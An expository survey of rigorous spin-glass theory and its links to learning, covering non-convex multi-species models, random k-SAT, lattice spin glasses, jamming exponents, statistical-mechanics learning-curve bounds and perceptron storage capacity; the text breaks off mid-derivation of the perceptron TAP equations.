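A restricted Boltzmann machine has the same structure. It is a neural network with a layer of visible units, which represent the data, a layer of hidden units, and weights only between the two layers. *High-temperature free energy for non-convex mean-field spin glasses with Mattis interactions* (2026) cites these machines as a motivation for studying such covariances. However, the theorems concern independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on each other.

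Guerra's interpolation now requires two reference values, $q_A$ and $q_B$. At the solvable end of the path, each spin in $A$ has a random field of variance $\beta^2q_B/2$, and each spin in $B$ one of variance $\beta^2q_A/2$. The same calculation as for the SK model gives

$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{8}\Big[(1-q_A)(1-q_B)-\mathbb E_t(x-q_A)(y-q_B)\Big].$$

In the SK model the error term was a square, $(R-q)^2$, so dropping it gave an upper bound. The product here can be positive or negative. If both reference values are 0.5, overlaps of 0.7 and 0.7 contribute $+0.04$, but overlaps of 0.7 and 0.3 contribute $-0.04$.

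Guerra and Toninelli's proof that the free energy converges fails for the same reason. The proof splits the system into blocks and requires the average of the blocks' covariances to be at least the covariance of the whole. With two equal blocks, if $(x,y)$ is $(0.8,0.8)$ in one and $(0.4,0.4)$ in the other, the average of the products is 0.40 and the product of the averages is 0.36, so the condition holds. If the pairs are $(0.8,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.8)$, the product of the averages is still 0.36 but the average of the products is 0.32, so the condition fails.

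Strong enough couplings within the groups restore convexity. Kim writes the error term for a general multi-species model as a quadratic form. For two equal groups, with coupling variance $a$ within groups and $b$ between them, it is proportional to

$$a(x-q_A)^2+2b(x-q_A)(y-q_B)+a(y-q_B)^2 ,$$

which is never negative exactly when $a\ge b$. Adriano Barra, Pierluigi Contucci, Emanuele Mingione and Daniele Tantari proposed a Parisi formula for convex models and proved that it is an upper bound. Panchenko (2013), in *The free energy in a multi-species Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved the matching lower bound. Each group has its own overlap, and ultrametricity within each group does not show how the groups' trees fit together. Panchenko found a multi-species version of the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities, which forces the overlap within each group to be a function of the overlap of the whole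 system.

### Which critical point is the right one

For non-convex models, the replica method gives an incomplete answer. In the replica-symmetric case, the answer involves the overlaps $p_A$ and $p_B$ (here normalised by $N$) and the strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ of random fields on the two groups, through the function

$$J(s,p)=\psi(s_A,s_B)-s_Ap_A-s_Bp_B+t\,p_Ap_B,\qquad t=\frac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

The value of $J$ is the amount by which the free energy falls below the annealed value, $\log2+\beta^2/8$. $\psi$ is the same quantity for spins acted on only by the random fields. With symmetry breaking, the four numbers become functions on the interval from 0 to 1.

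Physicists predict that the true value of the free energy is a critical value of $J$, meaning the value of $J$ at a point where all its derivatives vanish. Chen and Mourrat (2023) call this the main takeaway of the replica method in *On the free energy of vector spin glasses with non-convex interactions*, and prove it assuming that the free energy converges. But $J$ may have several critical points, and physicists usually do not specify which one to use.

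The usual Parisi formula minimises $J$ over $p$ and then maximises over $s$. In the bipartite model, if $s_A$ is positive, one can set $p_B=0$ and let $p_A$ grow, and $J$ falls without limit. The same happens if $s_B$ is positive. The maximum is therefore at $s=0$, where the minimum over $p$ is zero, so the formula gives the annealed free energy at every temperature. This is absurd, since at $\beta=3$ it implies an entropy of about −0.43 per spin.

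Jean-Christophe Mourrat proposed to settle the choice with a differential equation. Let $f(t,s_A,s_B)$ be the gap below the annealed value when the couplings and the random fields are both present. Gaussian integration by parts shows that its derivative with respect to $t$ is the mean of $xy/4$, and that its derivatives with respect to $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the means of $x/2$ and $y/2$. If the overlaps hardly fluctuate, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

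$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_A}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_B},\qquad f(0,\cdot)=\psi .$$

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which also occurs in classical mechanics. It has exactly one solution in a suitable generalised sense, so it selects a single value. At low temperature the overlaps do fluctuate, and the equation's variables must be functions instead of $s_A$ and $s_B$.

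In October 2025, the review *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* (2025) still described models like the bipartite one as having "so far resisted complete analysis". Chen, Issa and Mourrat (2026), in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spin glasses with centered Ising spins*, solved all multi-species models with ±1 spins and no external field in June 2026. They proved that $\psi$ is convex, with some help from ChatGPT. For a convex starting function, a classical formula by Eberhard Hopf solves the equation, and the free energy follows from

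$$\sup_p\,\inf_s\,J(s,p).$$

The only change from the usual Parisi formula is the order of the two operations.

A strong external field breaks this proof. A field on a ±1 spin makes one value more likely than the other, and Chen and colleagues note that $\psi$ is no longer convex once that probability exceeds about 0.79 in one of the groups. This corresponds to a field of about $h=0.66$. Later papers found ways around the problem:

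- In September, Ho (2026), in *Convergence of the free energy of vector spin glasses with non-convex interactions*, proved that the free energy converges without any convexity assumption. For spins with finitely many values, the error is at most of order $N^{-1/4}$.
- In October, Boursier and Mourrat (2026), in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species Ising spin glasses with external fields*, first fixed the average spin in each group, which makes the starting function convex again, and then optimised over these averages.
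- Also in October, Chen, Ho and Issa (2026), in *A formula for the free energy of non-convex vector spin glasses*, treated any bounded spins by fixing the proportion of spins at each value. It remains open in general whether their formula agrees with Mourrat's single equation.

The same structure appears in the perceptron. In *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, Chen and Mourrat (2026) add one auxiliary spin per training example. For certain smooth scoring rules, this turns the perceptron into a bipartite model with the weights in one group and the auxiliary spins in the other, and they prove a formula for its free energy when the weights are ±1. For general scoring rules, they derive a candidate formula and identify the steps that still need proof.

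### A few neighbours per spin

Random $k$-SAT has $N$ true-or-false variables and $rN$ clauses. Each clause involves $k$ randomly chosen variables and forbids one of their $2^k$ combinations of values. The energy is the number of violated clauses. The question is how large $r$ can be before no assignment satisfies every clause.

The expected number of solutions gives a first upper bound on the threshold. Any given assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability $(1-2^{-k})^{rN}$, so for $k=3$ the expected number tends to zero as $N$ grows when $r$ is above 5.19. The true threshold is lower because rare formulas with many solutions dominate the average. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used the cavity method with one step of symmetry breaking to predict a threshold of about 4.267 for $k=3$.

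Adding one clause shows what differs from the SK model. Let $V$ be 1 if a configuration violates the new clause and 0 otherwise. The clause changes $\log Z$ by

$$\log\big(1-(1-e^{-\beta})\langle V\rangle\big)=-\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{(1-e^{-\beta})^n}{n}\,\langle V\rangle^n .$$

The power $\langle V\rangle^n$ is the probability that $n$ independent draws from the Gibbs measure all violate the clause, which means that every draw takes the forbidden value at each of the clause's $k$ variables. Averaged over the random clause, this probability is $\langle A_n^k\rangle$, where $A_n$ is half the fraction of variables on which the $n$ draws agree. For two draws, $A_2=(1+R)/4$ depends only on their overlap $R$, and the three overlaps among three draws determine $A_3$. For four or more draws, $A_n$ also depends on quantities that the overlaps between pairs do not determine, such as the average over all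 variables of the product of four draws' spins. In the SK model, the couplings are so weak that only the terms with pairs remain.

Silvio Franz and Michele Leone showed in 2003 that Guerra's interpolation still gives an upper bound. With a reference value $Q_n$ for each $n$, the error terms have the form

$$A_n^k-k\,Q_n^{k-1}A_n+(k-1)\,Q_n^k ,$$

which is the height of the curve $A^k$ above its tangent at $Q_n$. It cannot be negative because $A_n$ and $Q_n$ are not. Replica formulas therefore give upper bounds on the satisfiability threshold.

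The matching lower bound is harder to prove. Panchenko's proof for the SK model identifies the joint distribution of the pairwise overlaps, but a proof here also needs the joint distribution of the $A_n$ for $n\ge4$, which ultrametricity does not provide.

Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun avoided this problem in 2015 by working directly with the satisfiability threshold. They proved that for every sufficiently large $k$ the threshold exists and equals the one-step prediction, which for large $k$ is

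$$r_{\text{sat}}=2^k\log2-\frac{1+\log2}{2}+o(1).$$

This threshold is half a clause per variable below the value given by the expected number of solutions. Near the threshold, the solutions form clusters in which most variables have fixed values. The number of solutions varies too much between formulas for a second-moment argument to work, so Ding, Sly and Sun counted clusters instead. When $k$ is large, few variables can change within a cluster, and those that can form small groups, which keeps the estimates manageable.

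Their proof does not cover small $k$ such as 3. For $k=3$, algorithms analysed in the early 2000s find solutions with good probability up to $r\approx3.52$, and a refined counting argument from 2009 rules out solutions above about 4.49. The predicted threshold of 4.267 lies between these bounds. The interpolation bound does not require large $k$, so the main missing step is a proof that formulas just below the predicted threshold have solutions.

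### Lattice models of real materials

The Edwards–Anderson lattice model gives each spin a position, as in a real alloy. Chatterjee describes this model as far less understood than the SK model.

The SK proofs do not carry over to the lattice because the overlap of two configurations does not determine the covariance of their energies there. For example, reversing all the spins in one half of a cube with 100 spins along each side gives a configuration that has overlap 0 with the original. In the SK model, the energies of these two configurations would be almost uncorrelated. On the lattice, a coupling's contribution to the energy changes only if exactly one of the two neighbouring spins is reversed. This happens for 10,000 couplings across the dividing plane, out of nearly three million, so the energies have a correlation of 0.993.

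Physicists disagree about the low-temperature phase in three dimensions. Some expect Parisi's theory to hold in some form, and some defend the droplet picture, which Daniel Fisher, David Huse and others developed in the 1980s from scaling arguments about reversing compact regions of spins.

| | RSB picture | Droplet picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pure states without a field | infinitely many | two, which are mirror images |
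| Phase transition in a magnetic field | yes | no |
| Cost of reversing a region as large as the sample | can stay of order one | grows as a power of its size |

In the 1990s, Charles Newman and Daniel Stein proved that the SK picture cannot carry over to the lattice unchanged. On an infinite lattice, shifting all the couplings by one site does not change an overlap distribution defined by averaging over all sites. Because the couplings are independent, any quantity that stays the same under such shifts has the same value in almost every sample, but in Parisi's theory the overlap distribution varies from sample to sample.

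Newman and Stein also pointed out that the state near a fixed site may never converge as one adds more spins around the outside. To describe this, they introduced the metastate, a probability distribution over the states of an infinite system that gives how often each state occurs as the sample grows. The metastate allows a modified version of Parisi's picture. In this version, each state drawn from the metastate is a mixture of ultrametrically arranged pure states, and the variation found between samples in Parisi's theory occurs between these draws instead. Newman and Stein called this the non-standard picture and gave further arguments against it.

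Read (2014), in *Short-range Ising spin glasses*, replied by applying Parisi's scheme to the metastate. The calculation leads to the non-standard picture. Read therefore thinks that Newman and Stein had found the correct reading of the theory, and that their arguments against it are inconclusive. The derivation relies on a field theory built on replicas, so it shows what the theory implies but does not prove how the lattice model behaves. Others on the RSB side preferred to speak of pure states in finite samples, the only samples a simulation can examine, but Read considers that notion ill-defined.

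The calculation also predicts that, above six dimensions, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable pure states within a window of side $W$ grows as $W^{d-4}$, where $d$ is the dimension. In eight dimensions with $W=10$, this logarithm is of order $10^4$, far below the limit of order $10^7$ set by the window's boundary. As a test, Read proposes measuring the corresponding exponent numerically in lower dimensions.

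Simulations have not settled the dispute. In three dimensions, the droplet picture predicts that the chance of an overlap near zero falls roughly as $L^{-0.2}$ for samples of side $L$, a decrease of only 24% between $L=8$ and $L=32$. In 2010 the Janus collaboration simulated cubes up to $L=32$ and found that the chance stayed roughly constant, as the RSB picture predicts. In 2012 Burcu Yucesoy, Helmut Katzgraber and Jonathan Machta counted samples whose overlap distribution has a sharp peak near zero. The proportion of such samples grew with system size in the SK model but not on the lattice. This result favours a picture with two pure states, but defenders of RSB disputed the comparison.

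### A theorem about the equations of jamming

Physicists have also applied Parisi's scheme to hard spheres, which jam into a rigid packing under compression. At jamming, the number of pairs separated by a small gap $g$ follows the power law $g^{-\alpha}$, and the number of contacts with a weak force $F$ follows $F^{\theta}$. In 2014 Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Francesco Zamponi derived these exponents for spheres in infinite dimension from three numbers in the replica solution, $a=0.29213$, $b=0.70787$ and $c=0.41574$. To numerical precision $a+b=1$, but they could not prove it. The relation implies

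$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2+\theta},$$

which Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had derived without replicas by assuming that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable.

Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, prove that $a+b=1$. The replica equations contain a positive function $p(t)$ and a function $f(t)$ that falls from 1 to 0. Multiplying the equation for $p$ by $f(1-f)$ and integrating gives

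$$c\,(I_3-2I_2)=(1-a-b)\,I_1,$$

$$I_1=\int p\,f(1-f)\,dt,\qquad I_2=\int p\,f^2(1-f)\,dt,\qquad I_3=\int p\,(f')^2\,dt .$$

In Parisi's solution the smallest curvature is zero, as in the SK model, and this implies $I_3=2I_2$. The left-hand side is therefore zero. Since $I_1$ is positive, $a+b$ must equal 1.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 found the proof almost unaided, in a conversation of 40 prompts that began with a numerical check of the conjecture. Parisi and Zamponi pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, and the model corrected them.

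The theorem is about the replica equations, not the spheres. Parisi and Zamponi assume that the full solution exists, is unique, and has the power-law form near jamming. A theorem about the spheres would have to start from the random packings and show that their gaps and forces follow these laws as the dimension grows. This difference matters because replica equations can be wrong. In the SK model, the energy of −0.798 follows correctly from the replica-symmetric equations, but those equations do not describe the model at low temperature. The evidence that the equations are right is better for jamming, because they agree with Wyart's mechanical argument.

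## Learning curves bounded without replicas, 1990 to 1996

A learning curve shows how often a trained network misclassifies new inputs, as a function of the number of training examples. Around 1990 physicists used replicas to calculate such curves for student networks learning from a teacher network. In some of these curves the error dropped suddenly to zero, which the theorems of the time did not predict. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues proved that such drops occur in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1994, journal version 1996). Their argument uses only elementary probability, but for the perceptron it places the drop at a larger number of examples than the replica method does.

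### The jumps that replicas predicted

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) concluded in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* that the number of examples $P$ generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights $N$ for the error to fall appreciably. The natural variable is therefore $\alpha=P/N$, the number of examples per weight. For smooth networks with continuous weights, they found that the error eventually falls as an inverse power of $\alpha$. Networks with discrete weights can behave differently.

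The standard example is a perceptron whose weights are each +1 or −1, learning from a teacher of the same kind. In 1990 Géza Györgyi used replicas to study a student chosen at random from all the perceptrons that fit every example. The student's error falls slowly at first, then drops to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight, because the teacher is then the only perceptron that fits the data. Haussler and colleagues note that exhaustive computer searches for up to 32 weights are consistent with this result, and mathematicians have since proved the threshold.

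Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), found the same kind of transition and showed that the state of perfect generalisation can coexist with a metastable spin-glass state. A student that changes its weights in small random steps could therefore remain stuck in a poor state even when only the teacher's weights fit the data.

In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) applied replicas to networks whose many hidden units vote on the output. They predicted a sudden drop in error for continuous weights as well as binary ones.

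### What worst-case theory could say

Computer scientists already had a fully proved theory of learning curves. Its central quantity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. If the class contains the target, any function in the class that fits all $P$ examples has an error of at most about $d/P$, ignoring logarithms. If the target is outside the class, the error of the function with the fewest training errors exceeds the lowest error in the class by at most about $\sqrt{d/P}$.

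These bounds hold for every distribution of inputs and every target, and no bound that general can be substantially better. They are consistent with the replica curves, since a smooth upper bound can lie above a curve that jumps. But they do not show the jump, and they give no information when there are fewer examples than $d$. Haussler and colleagues point to experiments on handwritten characters in which networks sometimes generalised well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights.

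For a finite class, a bound of this kind takes two lines to prove. A function with error above $\varepsilon$ fits $P$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^P$. There are $2^N$ perceptrons with ±1 weights, so the probability that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is at most $2^N(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$. This vanishes as $N$ grows if

$$\varepsilon>1-2^{-1/\alpha}.$$

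At 1.448 examples per weight, the bound allows an error of 38%. It implies zero error only when it falls below the smallest error a wrong student can have, about $2/(\pi\sqrt N)$. For 1,000 weights, this takes about 34,000 examples.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire made an early attempt to connect the two theories in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (1991), by comparing the probability of a wrong prediction with the information that the next label provides. If a Bayesian learner gives the less likely label probability $p$, it errs with probability $p$, and the label provides at least $2p$ bits on average. The weights of a random ±1 teacher contain $N$ bits, so the learner makes at most $N/2$ mistakes on average, however many examples it sees. This limits the area under the learning curve but does not determine its shape.

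### Grouping hypotheses by their error

The two-line proof gives a loose bound because it treats every bad function as if its error were only just above $\varepsilon$. Most perceptrons disagree with the teacher on about half of all inputs, and a few examples rule out nearly all of these. Haussler and colleagues instead sorted the functions into shells by their true error and used the correct survival probability for each shell.

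Suppose that for each $N$ there is a class of at most $2^N$ functions, a fixed distribution of inputs and a target that belongs to the class. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- For some continuous function $s$ and all large $N$, at most $e^{Ns(\varepsilon)}$ functions have error $\varepsilon$. The function $s$ is the entropy bound.
- The number of different error values grows more slowly than any exponential in $N$.

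Let $P=\alpha N$, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the largest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$s(\varepsilon)\ge-\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

Then for every $\tau>0$, the probability that all functions that fit the $P$ examples have error at most $\varepsilon^*+\tau$ tends to 1.

To prove this, consider the functions with error $\varepsilon$. The expected number that fit all the examples is at most

$$e^{N[s(\varepsilon)+\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon)]}.$$

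For errors above $\varepsilon^*+\tau$, the exponent is at most $-cN$ for some constant $c>0$. There are too few shells to offset this decay, so the expected total number of bad survivors tends to zero. The probability that at least one exists is no larger than this expected number, so it also tends to zero. In physics terms, $-\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon)$ is an energy, and the error is at most the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the entropy is at least as large as this energy.

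The theorem covers every learner that fits the data, not only one that chooses at random. It also allows scales other than $N$. One example is learning a rule that outputs "true" when all the variables in some subset of $N$ binary variables are 1. If the target is always true, each random example eliminates about half the variables that could still belong to the rule. The bound correctly places a jump in the learning curve at about $\log_2N$ examples, or 10 for 1,000 variables, whereas the VC bound gives a number proportional to $N$. If the target is always false, the bound falls gradually.

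### The threshold at 1.448

For the perceptron with ±1 weights, let $R$ be the overlap of a student with the teacher. Two perceptrons disagree when the input falls between the two planes at which they change their answers. If the inputs have no preferred direction, this happens with probability equal to the angle between the weight vectors divided by $\pi$, so

$$\varepsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos R .$$

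A student with overlap $R$ agrees with the teacher on a fraction $(1+R)/2$ of the weights. The number of ways to choose these weights is a binomial coefficient, which gives the entropy bound

$$s=-\frac{1+R}{2}\log\frac{1+R}{2}-\frac{1-R}{2}\log\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

Students with overlap $R$ disappear once $\alpha$ exceeds the ratio of $s$ to $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$:

| Overlap $R$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Entropy $s$ | $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ | Ratio |
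|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.295 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 1.431 |
| 0.7 | 0.253 | 0.423 | 0.292 | 1.448 |
| 0.75 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.261 | 1.441 |

The ratio peaks at about 1.448, near $R=0.7$. The bound on the error therefore falls from 0.5 at one example per weight to about 0.25 just below 1.448, then drops to zero. Just before the drop, any student other than the teacher that still fits all the data very probably has an error in a narrow range, between 0.23 and 0.28 at $\alpha=1.441$.

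The theorem guarantees only that the error is below any fixed $\tau$. A proof that the error is exactly zero must also rule out students that differ from the teacher in just a few weights. There are $N$ students that differ in one weight, each with an error of about $2/(\pi\sqrt N)$, so the expected number of them that fit all the examples is about $Ne^{-2\alpha\sqrt N/\pi}$, which tends to zero.

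The shell sum also works for finite systems. With 1,000 weights and 1,600 examples, the probability that any perceptron other than the teacher fits all the data is less than one in ten billion.

Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already derived the value 1.448 in 1989. For inputs that are random ±1 vectors, Eric Baum and Yuh-Dauh Lyuu proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1992), lowered this to 1.44797. Haussler and colleagues added a bound on the whole learning curve and a theorem that applies to other classes.

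*Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) uses the same competition to explain why a perceptron learns smoothly with continuous weights but not with ±1 weights. With continuous weights, the entropy near the teacher behaves like $\log\varepsilon$. The sum $\log\varepsilon-\alpha\varepsilon$ is largest at $\varepsilon=1/\alpha$, so the typical error falls gradually as $\alpha$ grows. With ±1 weights, the entropy near the teacher is only about $\frac{\pi^2}{2}\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, much less than the energy $\alpha\varepsilon$. There are too few nearly correct students for any of them to fit all the training examples, so the error cannot approach zero gradually.

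### Why the bound misses 1.245

The shell sum is an annealed average because it gives the expected number of wrong students that fit the data. At 1.3 examples per weight, this number grows like $e^{0.046N}$, which is about $e^{46}$ for 1,000 weights. But according to the replica calculation, a typical training set of this size leaves no wrong student. Rare training sets account for the average, as rare cases did in the earlier two-valued example, because students that agree with each other on most inputs tend to fit the same training sets.

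Haussler and colleagues avoided replicas because nobody had justified the exchange of limits. They also examined how much a bound based only on shell sizes could be improved. For almost any entropy bound $s$, now measured in bits, they constructed a class with those shell sizes in which some wrong function survives with non-vanishing probability as long as $2\alpha\varepsilon\le s(\varepsilon)$. For the perceptron's shell sizes, this condition can hold up to $\alpha\approx1.22$, so no argument that uses only the sizes can prove a threshold below 1.22. Reaching 1.245 would require either a sharper use of the sizes or information about how the survival of different students is correlated.

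They concluded that statistical physics can be made rigorous for finite classes if one leaves out replica calculations, and that it gives results VC theory does not. But one has to know the distribution of inputs to calculate $s$, while VC theory requires only the class of functions.

### When no hypothesis fits every example

If the class does not contain the target, or if the data are noisy, the best function has some error $\varepsilon_{\min}>0$. The learner then chooses a function with the fewest training errors. A worse function, with error $\varepsilon$, survives only if it does at least as well as the best one on the training set. The probability of this is at most

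$$\big[1-(\sqrt\varepsilon-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\min}})^2\big]^P .$$

For $\varepsilon_{\min}=0$ this is $(1-\varepsilon)^P$, as before. If the best function has error 0.05 and a worse one has error 0.25, the logarithm of the bound falls by 0.079 per example, compared with 0.288 if the best error were zero, so ruling out the worse function with the same confidence takes about 3.6 times as many examples.

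The theorem has the same form with this change, but the jump in the bound is easily lost. In one variant, Haussler and colleagues remove all students too close to the teacher. The jump disappears once $\varepsilon_{\min}$ exceeds 0.01224, which happens if every remaining student differs from the teacher in at least 0.04% of its weights. With Gaussian noise on the inputs, a jump to a nonzero error remains as long as $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is below 0.01969. These thresholds apply to the bound, and the true curve may jump where the bound does not.

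Seung and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the annealed approximation used in physics. It agreed well with replica results when the student could match the teacher exactly, but generally gave the wrong shape of learning curve when the student could not. In those cases the replica calculation can also show a genuine spin-glass phase.

Continuous weights are harder still because the sum over functions diverges. One remedy is to choose a finite set of functions, with at least one close to each function in the class, and then apply the bound for imperfect fits. A finer set contains a better approximation to the target but also more wrong functions. Haussler and colleagues did not consider this a definitive solution, and called the restriction to finite classes their theory's most glaring weakness.

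### What later learning theory took from it

Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, removed the need to know the distribution of inputs. They proved that the errors measured on the training set can replace the unknown true errors in the shell sizes, with some loss of precision. Suppose one function makes no training errors, all the others are wrong on half the training examples, and every true error is within 0.2 of the measured one. The others then have true errors of at least 0.3, so they can be ignored when bounding the error of the best function. The training errors are more spread out than the true ones, which loosens the bound even for very large samples. They also found that localised Rademacher complexities, a later tool that measures the complexity of a class only near its best functions, appear to rely on roughly the same idea.

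After experiments in 2016 showed that deep networks can fit random labels, Martin and Mahoney revived the physicists' learning curves as an explanation. They treated label noise as a reduction in $\alpha$ and early stopping as an increase in temperature. A network could then cross from good to poor generalisation when part of its data becomes noise. The analogy is qualitative, and they left quantitative predictions for future work.

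In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved a count for typical training sets, which the shell sum does not provide. They studied linear classifiers with continuous weights on two kinds of noisy data, when the number of examples per dimension is small enough. They found, to leading exponential order, what fraction of the classifiers that fit all the data has each overlap with the true direction. All but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same error. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, however, gradient descent found classifiers with clearly lower errors than the typical one at every ratio tested, from 0.01 to 1 example per dimension. A student chosen at random from those that fit the data, as the replica calculations of 1990 assumed, can therefore be a poor model of a trained one.

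## How many patterns a network can store, 1985 to 2026

At least one set of weights fits every example when a teacher supplies the labels, but such a set may not exist when the labels are random. With no rule to learn, the network can only memorise. Its storage capacity is the largest number of random patterns it can store per weight or per neuron. Between 1985 and 1989, physicists used the replica method to calculate capacities of 2 for a perceptron with continuous weights, about 0.833 for one with ±1 weights, and about 0.138 for Hopfield's network. Mathematicians have proved both perceptron values, the one for ±1 weights only in July 2026, but not the value for Hopfield's network.

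### Gardner's volume

In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked what fraction of all weight vectors stores $\alpha N$ random patterns. Take weight vectors $w$ of length $\sqrt N$. Since the labels are coin flips, one can multiply each pattern by its label and obtain a vector $g^\mu$ whose entries are again random with mean 0 and variance 1. The perceptron stores the pattern with margin $\kappa$ if

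$$\frac{g^\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt N}\ge\kappa .$$

Each pattern restricts $w$ to a half-space, and Gardner's volume $V$ is the fraction of the sphere that lies in all $\alpha N$ half-spaces. From here on, $\kappa=0$ unless stated otherwise. The average of $V$ is then $2^{-\alpha N}$, which is positive for every $\alpha$, so the annealed average gives no limit on storage.

Gardner therefore computed the typical value of $\frac1N\log V$ with replicas, assuming that all pairs of solutions have the same overlap $q$. Let $\Psi(x)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. The result is the minimum over $q$ of

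$$\frac12\log(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\log\Psi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\,z\Big).$$

As patterns accumulate, the solutions crowd together and $q$ approaches 1. The argument of $\Psi$ is then very large. For large positive $x$, $\log\Psi(x)$ is about $-x^2/2$, and for large negative $x$ it is about 0. Half of the Gaussian variable's variance comes from positive values, so near $q=1$ the formula behaves like

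$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\Big(1-\frac\alpha2\Big).$$

For $\alpha<2$ this rises to plus infinity, and the minimum is finite and lies at some $q<1$. For $\alpha>2$ it falls to minus infinity, so no weights are left. The capacity is therefore 2. With a margin $\kappa$, the same reasoning gives a capacity of $1/\mathbb E_z\max(z+\kappa,0)^2$, which is about 0.52 at $\kappa=1$.

Thomas Cover had already shown in 1965, by counting the regions into which planes divide space, that $N$ weights can store about $2N$ random patterns without a margin (recounted in Gong and Li, 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*). His count implies that the probability of storing $P$ patterns equals the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ coin tosses. This is one half at $P=2N$. With 1,000 weights, it is about 99% for 1,900 patterns and 1.5% for 2,100.

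Cover's count gives neither the volume nor the capacity with a margin. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula in 2003 for every $\kappa\ge0$, using the problem's convexity. Lengthening a weight vector that satisfies all the constraints keeps it inside every half-space, so they could replace the sphere with a solid ball, in which the solutions form a convex set. Inequalities for convex sets limit how much a random point in the set can fluctuate, so the overlap of two random solutions concentrates, as the cavity calculation requires. For negative $\kappa$, lengthening a vector can violate a constraint, so the argument fails.

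### Weights of plus or minus one

If every weight is +1 or −1, the solutions are corners of a cube and the convexity is gone. The replica-symmetric formula for the logarithm of the number of solutions per weight becomes

$$S(\alpha)=-\frac{\psi(1-q)}{2}+\mathbb E_z\log\big[2\cosh(\sqrt\psi\,z)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\log\Psi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\,z\Big),$$

evaluated where its derivatives with respect to $q$ and $\psi$ vanish. Looking for the point where $q$ reaches 1, as Gardner did for continuous weights, gives a capacity of $4/\pi\approx1.27$. This is impossible, because a typical set of more than $N$ patterns has no solution.

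Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead proposed in 1989 that the capacity is the value of $\alpha$ at which $S$ reaches zero, about 0.833. Beyond this point the formula would give a negative entropy, as the symmetric solution of the SK model does at low temperature. The overlap there is only 0.564, so two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights just before the solutions run out.

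The expected number of solutions, $2^{N-P}$, gives only the upper bound 1 because a few favourable sets of patterns dominate the average. Even with two patterns, the fraction of directions that satisfy both constraints depends on the angle $\theta$ between $g^1$ and $g^2$. It is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, which is one half when the vectors point the same way, one quarter when they are perpendicular and zero when they are opposite. With many patterns, such differences multiply. For small $\alpha$, expanding the formula for $S$ shows that the typical number of solutions is below the average by a factor of about $e^{N\alpha^2/\pi^2}$, or roughly $e^{10}$ for 10,000 weights and 1,000 patterns. At 0.9 patterns per weight, a network with 1,000 weights has $2^{100}$ solutions on average but typically none.

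Before 2018, the proved bounds on the capacity were weak. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche in 1998, and Talagrand in 1999, showed that it lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some small positive constant $\varepsilon$.

### The average solution and how to compute it

The proofs remove the fluctuations by first locating the centre of the solution set. The tool is a set of equations that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer wrote down in 1977 for the average spins $m_i$ of a single SK sample:

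$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}\sum_jg_{ij}m_j-\beta^2(1-q)\,m_i\Big),\qquad q=\frac1N\sum_im_i^2 .$$

These are the TAP equations. The last term subtracts spin $i$'s effect on its own field. Spin $i$ shifts the average of spin $j$ by about $\beta g_{ij}m_i(1-m_j^2)/\sqrt N$, and this shift acts back on spin $i$ through the same coupling. Summed over $j$, these effects amount to $\beta^2(1-q)m_i$.

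The perceptron needs two vectors. The entry $m_i$ approximates the average of weight $i$ over all solutions, and $n_a$ measures how hard pattern $a$ pushes on the weights. With $G$ the matrix whose rows are the patterns $g^a$, the equations are

$$n=F\Big(\frac{Gm}{\sqrt N}-(1-q)\,n\Big),\qquad m=\tanh\Big(\frac{G^{\mathsf T}n}{\sqrt N}-d\,m\Big),$$

where $d$ is a similar correction factor and the functions act on each entry. The argument $x$ of $F$ is the average field that pattern $a$ would see if nobody enforced its constraint. Across solutions to the other constraints, the field is Gaussian with mean $x$ and variance $1-q$. Requiring it to be positive raises its mean by $(1-q)F(x)$, and this defines $F$.

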